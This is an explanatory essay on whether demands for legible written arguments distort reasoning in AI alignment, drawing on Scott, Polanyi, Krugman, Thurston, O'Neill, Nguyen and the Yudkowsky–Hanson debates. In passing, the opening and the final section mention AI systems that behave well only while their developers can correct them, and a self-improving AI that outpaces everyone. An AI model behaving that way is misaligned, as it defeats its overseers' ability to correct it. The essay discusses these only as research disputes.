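# Whether demands for legible written arguments distort thinking about AI alignment

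## What it means to demand that an argument be written down

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Many of the questions that divide researchers concern systems nobody has built. They disagree, for example, about whether a system that behaves well while its developers can correct it will still do so once they can't, and whether methods for supervising present models will work on models that understand the task better than the supervisor does. Experiments on present systems provide evidence on both questions, but researchers disagree about how far the results apply to future systems. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but someone who predicts that a training method will fail on a much more capable system may wait years to find out. If the prediction concerns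 a catastrophe, the answer may come too late to be useful.

Where people can't yet tell from results who is right, they have to rely on reasons, so the form of those reasons matters more than in a field with quick feedback. Some people in alignment ask for a legible argument, one that states its claims, evidence and steps clearly enough for a stranger to check them and say where they fail, though it may still be wrong. Others answer that some of the best judgement in the field belongs to people who haven't put it in that form, or can't, and that insisting on the form discards what they know. Both sides borrow from older literature, one from work on governments and the other from work on skills.

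### Legibility, from states to arguments

This sense of "legible" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described the premodern state as partly blind because its officials knew very little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings, harvests or even identities. Surnames, standard weights, land registers and censuses made a population easier to read, and therefore easier to tax, conscript and govern.

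His clearest small example, from *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), is a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. For locals, the name carries the most useful fact about the road. But four other nearby towns have their own Durham Roads, so an ambulance dispatcher might not know which one a caller means. State maps call the road Route 77, a name that doesn't indicate where the road goes but lets a stranger find it. Similarly, five colleagues who share an office may follow a two-sentence version of an argument, while a reader elsewhere needs every term defined and every step spelled out.

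In Scott's more famous examples, people rearrange the world to suit the record. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony first measured forests by their saleable timber, then planted forests that were easier to count, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. Yields held up for nearly a century, then fell once the trees had used up the soil built by the old mixed forest. In France, officials taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, so peasants built houses with fewer. The analogous worry about research is that if funders reward work that writes up well, researchers will drift towards questions that suit a write-up, and readers of the resulting documents will not see what is missing.

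People who cite Scott against demands for legibility tend to leave out how much he conceded. He called administrative simplification an unremarkable tool of government, as necessary to welfare as to despotism, and held that it led to full-scale disaster only in combination with an ideology of total planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. He also recognized that local elites kept their communities hard to read on purpose, and that a local guide can manipulate an outsider who has no independent way to check. He wrote that practical knowledge often goes together with domination, monopoly and exclusion. Donald J. Boudreaux, in a reply that Cato Unbound published alongside Scott's essay, added that widely legible information lets strangers work together over long distances and brings ideas into contact with one another.

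Bloggers then took the term beyond government. Ribbonfarm's *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* (2010) presented Scott's cases as one predictable pattern of failure across dozens of fields, and in 2022 Elizabeth Van Nostrand applied the word to arguments, as "epistemic legibility". The analogy is imperfect because a reader who asks for an unwritten argument, unlike a surveyor mapping a village, can't be sure that there is anything to record.

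### Knowing without being able to tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, is the usual authority for the claim that people may well know something they can't write down. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins from the remark that we know things we cannot tell. A cyclist can balance without knowing how, and may ride perfectly well with an entirely mistaken theory of how it works. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still fail to recognise them in a patient.

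Polanyi distinguished focal awareness of a whole, such as a face, from subsidiary awareness of its parts, such as the set of the eyes, which a person relies on without attending to. He held that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once. Turning to the parts breaks up the whole. A batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball, and a person who repeats the word "table" twenty times, listening to the sound, loses track of its meaning. The complaint that having to spell out one's reasons can damage the judgement itself comes from this idea. But Polanyi also wrote that taking a skill or an appearance apart deepens a person's understanding of it, provided that they then put the parts together again.

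One experiment he describes bears closely on the demand for reasons. Psychologists briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they named the wrong ones. Anyone who had judged the subjects' expectations by these answers would have thrown out good knowledge. However, the experimenters could tell that the expectations were accurate only because they controlled the shocks and could compare. Someone with an equally strong feeling about how a future AI system will behave has no such record to point to, and a listener has no outcome to check the feeling against.

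LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, a guide to the concept, finds two readings of Polanyi's claim that some knowledge can't be put into words. On the weaker reading, people can use rules they haven't spelled out, and may do better for not trying to. On the stronger, nobody could spell the rules out at all. The guide suggests that Polanyi may have wanted both, using the strong claim to impress and retreating to the weak one when challenged. It also reports an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor that someone may know how to do a thing without being able to explain how it is done, but only if an explanation exists. Nyíri's *Tradition and Practical Knowledge* (1988) gave the objection some practical support. Computer programs were by then carrying out parts of medical diagnosis, using rules of thumb that their builders had drawn out of experienced doctors. The doctors' knowledge in those cases had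 been slow and difficult to put into words, but not impossible.

The *Tacit Knowledge* entry on the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers post their work, defines the term in the strong sense, as knowledge that a person can't properly pass on by spoken or written instruction. Someone who claims tacit knowledge about AI may not know whether it is of this kind or could be written down with a lot of effort.

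If a master can't state the rules, an apprentice has to pick them up by watching. Polanyi wrote in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), in a passage LSE quotes, that only a person who "surrenders himself to that extent uncritically" to imitating another can absorb rules that the master doesn't know either. The apprentice can't check the master's judgment before trusting it, because the ability to check is part of what the apprenticeship teaches.

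Polanyi thought this held for science as much as for crafts. Yu's *Tradition, Authority and Originality in a Post-critical Perspective* collects his remarks on how scientists pass on an intuition that no textbook contains through their daily work, including how they choose problems and respond to unexpected difficulties. This intuition stays local to particular laboratories because it passes only through personal contact. Yu's evidence includes the seventeen Nobel laureates who trained under J. J. Thomson and Ernest Rutherford at the Cavendish Laboratory, and a finding that laureates generally did not count specific knowledge as the most valuable thing they had learned from their masters. This evidence fits Polanyi's account, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that famous laboratories attract the ablest students and help their careers afterwards.

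The philosopher Karl Popper attacked "an obscurantist faith in the expert's special skill" and personal authority in a 1959 preface, which *Michael Polanyi and Karl Popper* (Jacobs and Mullins) quotes at length. He named nobody there, but Hosinski (1983), in *Process, Insight, and Empirical Method*, notes that Popper later confirmed he had meant Polanyi. People have therefore worried that talk of tacit knowledge shields experts from criticism for almost as long as there has been such talk. The worry has a basis in Polanyi's own account of learning, which requires a period in which the learner does not criticise.

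### Why an argument might not be on paper

Researchers sometimes leave an argument unwritten because it rests on tacit knowledge, but that is probably not the most common reason. A researcher may be able to write the argument out in full but not have spent the three weeks it would take. Or they may have it ready but decline to publish it because it describes a way to make AI systems more capable, because an employer forbids publication, or because it would embarrass a colleague. People on both sides of the dispute often call all of these cases "intuition", though a demand for writing has a different effect in each.

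When the obstacle is the time and effort that writing takes, demanding a written argument produces one, but the researcher spends weeks on it that would otherwise go into research. Someone else can do part of the work, for instance by interviewing the researcher and drafting the text. Whether readers gain more than the researcher loses is an open question, and the answer depends on how many people would act differently after reading the argument. The demand also takes much less time and effort from a quick and confident writer than from a slow one.

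A withheld argument is harder to get, because the holder already has a reason not to share it. If pressed, they may publish it and cause the harm they feared. They may also publish a censored version that looks weaker than the original, and readers will judge the view by that version. Showing the full text to a few trusted people helps somewhat, but everyone else must trust those people.

Someone who knows something they cannot fully put into words will not be able to write the argument down, however much time or goodwill they have. They can stay silent and lose their audience, or they can give an after-the-fact justification, a reason produced to defend a conclusion they reached in some other way, as the subjects in the shock experiment did when they named the wrong syllables. Readers who refute that reason will think they have refuted the judgement. Instead of an argument, such a person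 does better to offer worked examples, a period of working side by side, or a track record that compares their past judgements with what turned out to be true.

An outsider usually can't tell these situations apart. A person who had no argument would also say "I don't have time to write it up", "I can't share it" or "it's hard to explain", perhaps sincerely.

### What the two sides claim

Critics of the demand say that some correct considerations never get written down, and that a community that counts only written arguments will reason without them. They also say that the demand rewards polish. Few readers check every step, so a fluent writer with a poor argument can beat a clumsy writer with a good one. Finally, they say that a person who expects to defend every belief in writing may come to prefer beliefs that are easy to defend, and may stop noticing the evidence that actually persuaded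 them.

Defenders answer that unwritten views hide errors from everyone, including the people who hold them, because a step can seem sound for years until someone tries to write it down. They also say that a listener who hears a conclusion without reasons can assess only the speaker, and that this encourages deference, which means adopting a view because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons for it.

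These claims are compatible, since writing an argument down could make the same person lose some truths and notice some errors. Their force also depends on what the written argument is required for. A funder may require one before paying for a project, a stranger may require one before changing their mind, and a person may require one of themselves before believing anything. The claim about damage to the thinker's judgement is strongest against this private rule, and the claim about deference is strongest when other people must act on the conclusion. So a researcher can consistently trust a hunch enough to spend a year on it and agree that nobody else should have to fund it on their word.

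### A filter with numbers

The claims about lost truths, hidden errors and polish are partly claims about rates, which an invented example can make explicit. Suppose a group of researchers holds 100 considerations that bear on a question, 40 true and 60 false, and agrees to count only those that someone writes up convincingly. If half of the true ones and a fifth of the false ones pass, 20 true and 12 false considerations remain. The true share rises from 40% to 62.5%, but half of the true considerations are lost.

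Now suppose that polish counts for more than checking, so that 60% of the false considerations pass and half of the true ones still do. That leaves 20 true and 36 false. The group has lost the same 20 true considerations as before, and the share that is true has fallen from 40% to about 36%.

In general, let $p$ be the share of considerations that are true at the start, $t$ the fraction of true ones that pass, and $f$ the fraction of false ones that pass. The share of survivors that are true is

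$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

and, as long as the group starts with some of each, this is greater than $p$ exactly when $t > f$. Put in terms of odds, writing multiplies the odds that a consideration is true by $t/f$: by 2.5 in the first case and by about 0.83 in the second. The starting share drops out of the condition. So does the absolute number of truths lost: a filter that discards nine truths in ten still raises accuracy if it discards more than nine falsehoods in ten.

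The demand therefore makes the surviving collection less accurate only if it removes truths at a higher rate than errors, so its critics and defenders both need to compare the two rates. A newcomer deciding whether to believe a typical claim should care about accuracy, the share of claims that are true. But accuracy may be the wrong measure for an engineer looking for the one flaw that would make a safety plan fail, who should care more about the 20 truths that disappeared, since the flaw may be among them. The arithmetic also doesn't account for authors who find a mistake while drafting and repair the argument instead of dropping it, as is sometimes possible.

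Losing true considerations also creates a bias when most of the lost ones favour the same side. Suppose that 20 of the 40 true considerations suggest a system is dangerous and 20 suggest it is safe, and that people write up 5 of the first group and 15 of the second. Twenty truths survive, as before, and if 12 falsehoods survive with them, the accuracy is still 62.5%. But the surviving truths favour safety by three to one, although the full set was evenly balanced, and checking each surviving item more carefully won't reveal the bias. The bias could as easily favour either side. Results from tests on present systems are fairly easy to write up, while a researcher's unease about systems that don't exist yet is not, which would favour reassurance if the tests go well. But a vivid account of a catastrophe may be easier to write than an engineer's diffuse sense that such problems usually get fixed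 along the way.

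## What economics, mathematics and philosophy found about public justification

Nobody has measured these rates for alignment. But other fields have raised their standards for what counts as an argument, and sometimes people later found out what they had lost. In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, Paul Krugman describes how economists dropped a good idea about poverty for about thirty years because they couldn't put it into a mathematical model.

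### An idea that economists could not model

Between 1943 and 1958 a group of development economists argued that modernisation encourages further modernisation. A modern factory outperforms traditional production only if it sells a lot, and it can't sell a lot until other factories are paying modern wages. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, who started the discussion, imagined moving 20,000 workers from the land into one large shoe factory. The factory would probably lose money on its own. If many industries expanded together, the workers in each would buy what the others made, and all the industries could be profitable. He concluded that poor countries need a coordinated programme of investment, which economists came to call the Big Push.

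The argument depends on economies of scale, meaning that a producer's average cost falls as output grows. Large producers then have some power over prices, and until about 1975 economists could model a whole economy only if every firm in it was too small to affect prices. Krugman imagines how economists would have questioned Rosenstein-Rodan about his paper after 1960. If he had cited economies of scale to explain why a firm wouldn't build a smaller factory, they would have replied that this implied imperfect competition, which nobody could model, so the paper made no sense. By the time Krugman was a student in the 1970s, the theory seemed not so much wrong as meaningless. Meanwhile, economists wrote a huge literature on Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus labour, which left out economies of scale. Krugman thinks Lewis's idea was less interesting and rested on weak evidence, but economists had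 the tools to work on it.

He compares the episode to the history of European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century mapmakers relied on travellers' tales, so their maps showed Timbuktu and the River Niger, but also people with mouths in their stomachs. Later mapmakers included only places that reliable informants had visited with a sextant and compass. The coastlines became very accurate, but the interior went blank because the stricter standard had removed nearly everything about it, both true and false.

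Economists recovered the Big Push in 1989, when Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a model of it. In Krugman's simplified version, each good in the economy has $\ell$ workers available to make it. A traditional worker makes one unit. A modern firm needs $F + cQ$ workers to make $Q$ units, where $F$ is the fixed number needed to produce anything at all and $c$ is less than 1. To attract workers, it must also pay $w$ times the traditional wage, with $w$ greater than 1. It can't charge more than traditional producers do, so the price and the traditional wage are both set to 1.

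A firm that modernises alone sells the same $\ell$ units as before, because its customers are no richer. It makes a profit only if

$$\ell > w(F + c\ell).$$

If every firm modernises at once, each employs $\ell$ workers and makes $(\ell - F)/c$ units. Incomes rise with output, so people can buy them, and each firm makes a profit if

$$\frac{\ell - F}{c} > w\ell.$$

To illustrate the two conditions, suppose $\ell = 100$, $F = 40$, $c = 0.4$ and $w = 1.4$. A lone moderniser needs 80 workers to make 100 units, pays them 112, takes in 100 and loses 12. If all firms modernise together, each makes 150 units with 100 workers, pays them 140 and gains 10. So no firm wants to go first, although all would gain from moving together. This trap exists only when the wage premium is between 25% and 50%. Below that range a single firm would modernise unaided, and above it even a joint move would lose money.

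The model shows that the trap might exist, depending on measurable quantities, whereas earlier verbal accounts had made it sound inevitable. It also shows that fully informed, rational firms could get stuck, which critics of the Big Push had not seen. Many economists had thought the idea was nonsense because rational firms would simply adopt a better technology, and non-economists had thought it must involve culture, ignorance or short-sighted investors.

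### Whether the loss was worth it

Krugman tells this story in defence of modelling. He admires Albert Hirschman, whose *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958) was the last classic of the school, but he thinks Hirschman made things worse by treating informality as a virtue. Hirschman's ideas were very influential for a few years and then faded, because economists keep only what they can reproduce and teach. Krugman also argues that everyone uses models, since people who reject them reason with metaphors, which are models they haven't examined. He thinks the temporary loss of knowledge is unavoidable, and not only in economics. For example, nineteenth-century meteorologists studied wind and pressure but ignored the folk belief that certain clouds signal a coming storm. In 1919, a group of Norwegian scientists found that cloud shapes do show how a storm is developing.

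The case is weaker support for unwritten judgement than it may seem, because the development economists had written their ideas down. Rosenstein-Rodan published his paper in 1943, so people with better tools could go back to it later. The profession refused to accept an argument in prose, and the prose was vague enough that Krugman finds it hard to say exactly what some of the economists meant. The parallel in alignment would be a rule that only theorems or experiments count, which is much stricter than asking for a clear essay.

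Krugman's history also can't show how often the standard excludes true ideas. He chose an idea that came back, and he doesn't count the ideas that economists rightly discarded in the same years. A true idea that never came back wouldn't appear in a history like his. The cause of the school's decline is open to dispute too. Hirschman blamed attacks from neoclassical economists, who charged the school with misallocating resources, and from neo-Marxists, who charged it with excusing exploitation. Krugman says the crisis was about method, but he notes that the 1989 model takes three pages, two equations and one diagram, and wonders whether someone could have written it in 1955. If so, the standard was less to blame than the school and mainstream economists, who had stopped trying to understand each other.

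He advises modellers to look for good ideas among people who don't build models, then jokes that, strangely, he can't think of any. The difficulty is real, because people who apply a standard every day are badly placed to notice the ideas it excludes.

George Akerlof (2020) argues in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* that economics rewards "hard" work and penalises "soft" work, so economists neglect important problems that are difficult to approach in a hard way. In Krugman's account, better tools eventually bring neglected ideas back. If Akerlof is right, that may take a very long time, because young economists who want jobs will choose questions that suit existing tools. Akerlof wants journals and promotion committees to become much more tolerant about method.

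Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, extend the complaint to research on the very long-term future, calling the preference for hardness the main barrier that keeps academic economists out of it. The same complaint could apply to alignment, but claims of neglect are much easier to make than to test. Supporting one requires evidence that the neglected problem mattered and that softer methods would have made progress on it, and evidence for the second part is often missing.

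### What a published proof leaves out

Mathematics seems like the field where written argument should work best. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn published an article criticising colleagues who announced results without full proofs, including William Thurston, a geometer and Fields Medallist. People now often quote Thurston's reply as a general reflection on mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that they forget he was defending his own work against the charge that he had never fully published a famous proof.

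Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), says that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that papers convey only some of it. His example is the derivative, which a person can think of as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, as the best linear approximation to a function near a point, or as what appears under an ever more powerful microscope. Someone who knows all of these can do more than someone who knows one, but the differences start to disappear once a writer turns them into a formal definition. Thurston also says that two specialists can often pass on the solution to an important problem in a few minutes of conversation. The same proof takes an hour as a talk, and as a paper it takes 15 or 20 pages, which other specialists need hours or days to read. In conversation the specialists can draw, gesture and concentrate on whatever the listener hasn't understood,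 whereas the writer of a paper translates ideas into symbols that the reader then tries to translate back.

He found that words and logic could inhibit his intuitions while he worked, much as Polanyi's batsman misses the ball by looking at the bat. But he wanted mathematicians to write clearer and simpler proofs, so that any weakness would be easy to find, and he said explicitly that he did not want a weaker standard of proof.

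The essay describes Thurston's work on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers. He started on them as a graduate student and quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because they thought he was solving everything in it, and graduate students stopped working on it. Thurston was sure plenty of interesting questions remained, and he thought neighbouring fields would have advanced faster if people had stayed.

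Unpublished results were only a small part of the trouble. He had a backlog of results he had no time to write up, but he published at least the most important theorems, in what he calls respectable papers. He says these papers relied on background and insights that few readers had, and included cryptic remarks that most readers could not interpret, so newcomers faced a very high barrier. He also says that mathematicians want credit for theorems as well as answers, so a subject in which one person seems to be proving everything has little to offer anyone else.

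The papers were correct and in print, but hardly anyone could learn the subject from them. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) takes the story as evidence that mathematicians choose problems on which they expect a "contact of minds" with an audience. It also mentions a more extreme case, Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the *abc* conjecture in number theory, which was published in full but which only a handful of people can verify or understand.

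Thurston later conjectured that all three-dimensional spaces have a certain geometric structure, and he proved it for a large class, the Haken manifolds. This time he put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought. He mailed notes from his graduate course to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture. For other parts, it was the other way round. He was slow to publish proofs of everything he knew, which left room for others to find their own, and the subject thrived. When he did publish substantive parts of the proof, he got almost no response.

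A critic of legibility can cite this as a field that shrank when its leader published theorems and grew when he taught, but most of the teaching was on paper. Readers most often told Thurston that the notes were inspiring, that their seminar had just spent three weeks working out one section, and that more explanation would help. They wanted a more legible argument, and trying to follow the notes had shown them exactly where they needed it. The comparison is also loose, because the subject, Thurston's standing and the amount of credit he left for other people all changed between the two episodes, and any of these changes might account for part of the difference.

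He also reports that mathematicians very quickly began quoting his theorem, based on the existing documentation, the opinions of experts to whom he had explained the proof, and their "experience and belief" in him. Some of this was deference, but it was fairly safe because his earlier proofs had held up and he could supply the details when asked. Grigori Perelman proved the larger conjecture in 2002 and 2003, by a different method, as Thurston had thought likely. People who trust a colleague's intuition about future AI systems have no such record to rely on.

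In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that Thurston had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate. But they thought he had avoided their main concerns, "truth in advertising" in published research and getting proofs into the written record. They added that his analysis might fit other sciences better than mathematics, because other sciences have far less effective ways to check that a result is reliable. If so, alignment needs the informal understanding he describes more than mathematics does, but has fewer ways to catch a person whose understanding is wrong.

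Thurston still held the social view in 2010, when he wrote that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes the remark, which he posted on MathOverflow, a public website where mathematicians answer one another's questions in writing.

### Reasons made for the public

Economists and mathematicians mostly wrote for colleagues, but philosophers have asked what happens when experts must explain themselves to everybody. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill (2002) challenged the idea that more openness produces more trust. She said that people who know that everything they say or write will become public "may massage the truth". Her examples were head teachers and employers who write bland references, and officials who leave sensitive facts out of reports.

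Her evidence is thin. She offers examples and notes that reported trust in institutions fell in the same years that openness and auditing grew. But earlier in the lectures she had argued, quite convincingly, that what people tell pollsters is a poor guide to whom they trust. The examples are more convincing, because most people have read a reference whose writer was thinking about who else might see it.

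C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks she understated the damage. As he reads her, a doctor who must publish reasons will treat the patient as before and invent a reason for the form. He argues that the demand can also change the treatment. This is slightly unfair to O'Neill, who described in the same lectures how schools choose easier examinations and hospitals favour whatever shortens the waiting list. But she blamed targets and audits for that, whereas Nguyen traces the harm to something more general, the need to give reasons that an outsider can follow. His first argument has four steps:

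1. Public transparency demands that experts justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of the experts' actual reasons are not available to non-experts.
3. The demand therefore creates pressure to offer justifications in terms that non-experts can understand.
4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what experts do and what they say.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which he supports in two ways. First, some expert reasoning is fully explicit but takes training to assess, such as a statistician's view that someone has analysed data misleadingly. Second, some expertise is tacit. For example, an experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance from a baby's colour, movement and eye contact that it is ill.

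Nguyen calls the three degrees of this distortion deception, limitation and guidance. He illustrates them with the National Endowment for the Arts, the US government's arts funder, which members of Congress attacked because the plays it paid for did badly at the box office. If nobody could check its claims, the Endowment could choose plays on merit and make up another reason (deception). Because ticket sales are public, it might instead consider only plays that would sell reasonably well, and choose among those on merit (limitation). In the worst case, it would start picking plays because they would sell (guidance). Experts may at first pursue a public measure for a reward and later adopt it as their own goal. Sociologists who studied the published rankings of US law schools found that administrators initially weighed a school's rank against other things they valued, but within a decade most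 seemed to have made rank their main aim.

His clearest example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its existence it relied mainly on one figure, the share of donations that a charity spends on its own staff and administration. Donors understood this figure at once, and it seems a sensible check on waste. But charities competed for good ratings by cutting these costs, and some cut so much that they had too few staff and too little money to work properly. Donors presumably wanted to find the charity that did the most good, which is far harder to measure.

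Nguyen's second argument is about community membership rather than expertise. Some reasons, which he calls intimate reasons, are available only to members of a particular community, because outsiders either can't understand them or don't feel their force. He argues that such a community acts on many reasons of this kind, so requiring its members to justify themselves in outsiders' terms, as transparency does, distorts both their actions and the justifications they give. His example is a university programme for LGBTQ+ students that wanted to set up spaces for those students alone. The administrators understood the reasons but gave them much less weight than their worry about discrimination.

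He needs more support for the inference from "some reasons" to "many of the reasons", since a community might have a few private reasons and seldom act on them. He calls this argument a sketch. Unlike the first argument, it explains why two groups with the same training can fail to persuade each other.

He concedes that secrecy protects bias and corruption as well as skill, and that an outsider usually can't tell which is at work. One of his examples is his own profession. Philosophy departments used to hire people by an intuitive sense of who was "good at philosophy", which kept the field dominated by white men, and it took plain numbers to expose that. He therefore recommends occasional inspection, but objects to permanent inspection and to experts thinking as if an inspector were always watching.

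Nearly all of his evidence concerns measures such as overhead, rankings and ticket sales. Unlike a ranking, an essay lets its author explain the context, hedge, or write "I believe this more strongly than my arguments justify". So the studies he cites don't show that asking people for written arguments does comparable harm. However, he thinks inspecting experts' deliberations is more intrusive than inspecting their results, and asking a researcher why they expect a training method to fail is asking about their deliberations.

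Most of his cases are also about what people do, while the dispute in alignment is often about what they believe. His closest case to that dispute is an example from the philosopher Sophia Dandelet (2021). A woman believes that a man has sexually harassed her. She imagines the sceptical questions people would ask if she told them, raises her own standard of evidence to meet those questions, and begins to lose the belief. In 2022, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made a parallel argument about demands for easily checked reasoning. Dandelet's example shows how someone could lose a true belief this way, but it can't show how often that happens, or how often people drop a false belief because of the questions they imagine.

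### The readers of alignment writing

How far this applies to alignment depends on who is asking for the argument. Nguyen distinguishes transparency to the public from transparency to other experts, which he considers the gentlest kind. He thinks some understanding is still lost among experts, even between two departments in the same discipline, because every group of specialists has its own history and shorthand. But a researcher who asks a colleague to define a term, or to say which step of a plan fails, isn't forcing the colleague to reason like a beginner. O'Neill similarly wanted professionals to account for their work to people with enough time and experience to judge it. Much of the demand for legible arguments within alignment is of this kind, and Nguyen's first argument has little force against it.

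The worry that demands for legible arguments distort thinking has more force when a minister or a newspaper reader wants a five-minute explanation of why an AI system might turn against its developers. An honest answer may depend on details of training that take weeks to learn. The researcher will be tempted to offer a vivid story instead, and might in time start to prefer research that makes a good story.

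The same document often serves both audiences. Researchers write posts on the Alignment Forum mainly for one another, but anyone can read them, including journalists, officials and people looking for a sentence to ridicule. Nguyen points out that when people publish information for colleagues to reuse, hostile readers can also use it to judge them. A writer who has this in mind may well leave out a half-formed worry that a colleague could have developed.

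Funders are hard to classify as experts or non-experts, because some know the field well but have a hundred applications to read. Nguyen thinks a lack of time can have much the same effect as a lack of knowledge, since a rushed expert also relies on whatever is quick to assess.

Machine-learning researchers who doubt that AI is dangerous are a harder case still. They are obviously experts on AI systems, but it is disputed whether they are experts on the behaviour of systems much more capable than today's. In some fields outsiders can identify experts by what Nguyen calls a litmus test, a success that anyone can recognise, such as a bridge that stays up. Where there is no such test, he borrows a suggestion from the philosopher Philip Kitcher and follows a chain of trust from one field to the next. The public trusts the engineers because of the bridges, the engineers trust certain materials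 scientists, and so on as far as theoretical physics. In alignment the chain would presumably start with the people whose AI systems visibly work. But building a system that works today doesn't show that someone can foresee how a later one will fail, so even this first step of trust may be unjustified.

That lets a researcher decide that any critic who isn't persuaded is an outsider who can't follow the reasons. Sometimes this will be true, but a researcher with bad reasons would also like to believe it, so it's a poor idea to let researchers decide who is qualified to question them.

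Some of the drawbacks of writing for strangers arise because they can't question a finished text. O'Neill recalls that Socrates refused to write for this reason, and she argues that people place trust well when they can go back to a source and check what it told them. A forum post with comments allows some of this. A reader can tell the author which step they didn't follow, the author can fix it or admit that it rests on a hunch, and later readers can see the exchange. Thurston's mailing list worked in roughly this way, as its 1,200 readers told him which sections had taken them three weeks.

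## 2007 to 2017: Sceptics and funders ask for the case in writing

Much of the early writing on AI risk also took the form of blog posts with comments. Its most prolific author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that readers who have the whole argument and can understand it should care very little about who is making it.

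### When the argument replaces its author

Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving a reason. A listener might sensibly give the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. If both then present equally good, full technical cases, with references that check out, Yudkowsky thinks the geologist has at most a minor advantage. But if one speaker gives a strong argument and another a weak one, the first speaker's claim is still much more likely to be true after the listener learns that their credentials are equal.

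Probability theory calls this screening off, where knowing one fact makes a second fact uninformative about a claim. Yudkowsky's illustration is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time that it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Similarly, a true claim tends to have evidence and arguments in its favour, and experts form their opinions by looking at them. If the truth affects their opinions in no other way, then

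$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument, expert}) = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument}).$$

This holds only if the reader can see everything that connects the truth of the claim to the expert's belief. Yudkowsky built that condition into his example by having the speakers say that they couldn't give a better explanation to anyone. He wrote that the condition is never fully met in practice, because an expert is more likely to know of any evidence against the claim, and a reader can't make up for that by studying the evidence the expert did use. Judging a step in the argument may also take intuitions that come only from decades of experience. So he thought a statement about probability deserved slightly more belief if it came from E. T. Jaynes, who had worked on the subject for fifty years longer, than if it came from him. But he had also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and in that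 case the algebra was enough to show that Jaynes was wrong.

Robin Hanson, an economist who blogged alongside Yudkowsky, commented that people rarely give complete arguments to an audience able to follow them, and often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people more often make the opposite mistake, trusting authority when they could partly check the argument. A commenter writing 17 years later replied that popular cranks rely on audiences who overestimate their own ability to check. A partial check may miss a flaw that ruins the argument.

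The size of the unseen part matters, and odds make it easier to see how. Write $C$ for the claim, $A$ for the written argument and $E$ for the expert's endorsement. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid A,E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid A,E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A,C)}{P(E \mid A,\text{not } C)}.$$

The last factor measures how much evidence the endorsement still provides after the reader has taken the argument into account. It equals 1 when the argument screens off the endorsement, which then adds no further evidence.

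Suppose a reader starts at even odds on a claim and learns that a respected researcher believes it. If the reader thinks the researcher is four times as likely to endorse such a claim when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 4:1, or 80%. The researcher then publishes an argument, which the reader checks and finds supports the claim by 2:1. If the researcher had no other reasons, or only ones unrelated to the claim's truth, such as loyalty to a friend, the reader should drop to 2:1, or about 67%, because the endorsement had suggested stronger evidence than the researcher had. If the researcher also has independent unwritten evidence that supports the claim by 2:1, the combined odds are 4:1 and the reader should stay at 80%. Multiplying the original 4:1 by the argument's 2:1 would count the written argument twice.

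A track record could show which of these applies. Suppose 90 earlier claims had written arguments that looked about equally good, and 60 of the claims (67%) proved true. If the researcher endorsed 50 of the claims and 40 of those were true, the endorsed claims were right 80% of the time, so the endorsement added information beyond the arguments. If the researcher endorsed 60 and 40 were true, the rate was the same 67% as for all the claims, so the endorsement added nothing. Nobody has a record like this for claims about AI systems more capable than people, so two readers can agree about a written argument and still disagree about how much its author's confidence should count.

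### Hanson's demand for tested ideas

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do AI research could improve itself, use those improvements to make further ones, and quickly leave everyone else behind. He didn't think anyone could calculate how this would go, so he kept to a qualitative prediction. Hanson expected AI developers to share enough of their improvements that no single project would get far ahead.

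Yudkowsky had already put his case in writing at great length. Hanson complained that its central ideas were new and that nobody had tried them on anything else. In the post *Test Near, Apply Far*, he wrote that it is far too easy to invent theories and abstractions, so people should test them on familiar subjects before applying them to distant ones: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." For example, a company that doubts prediction markets should try them on topics that produce many similar forecasts in a short time, rather than on the far future. Hanson preferred to use the economics of growth for his own forecasts. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he said that thousands of researchers had vetted that field's abstractions over decades.

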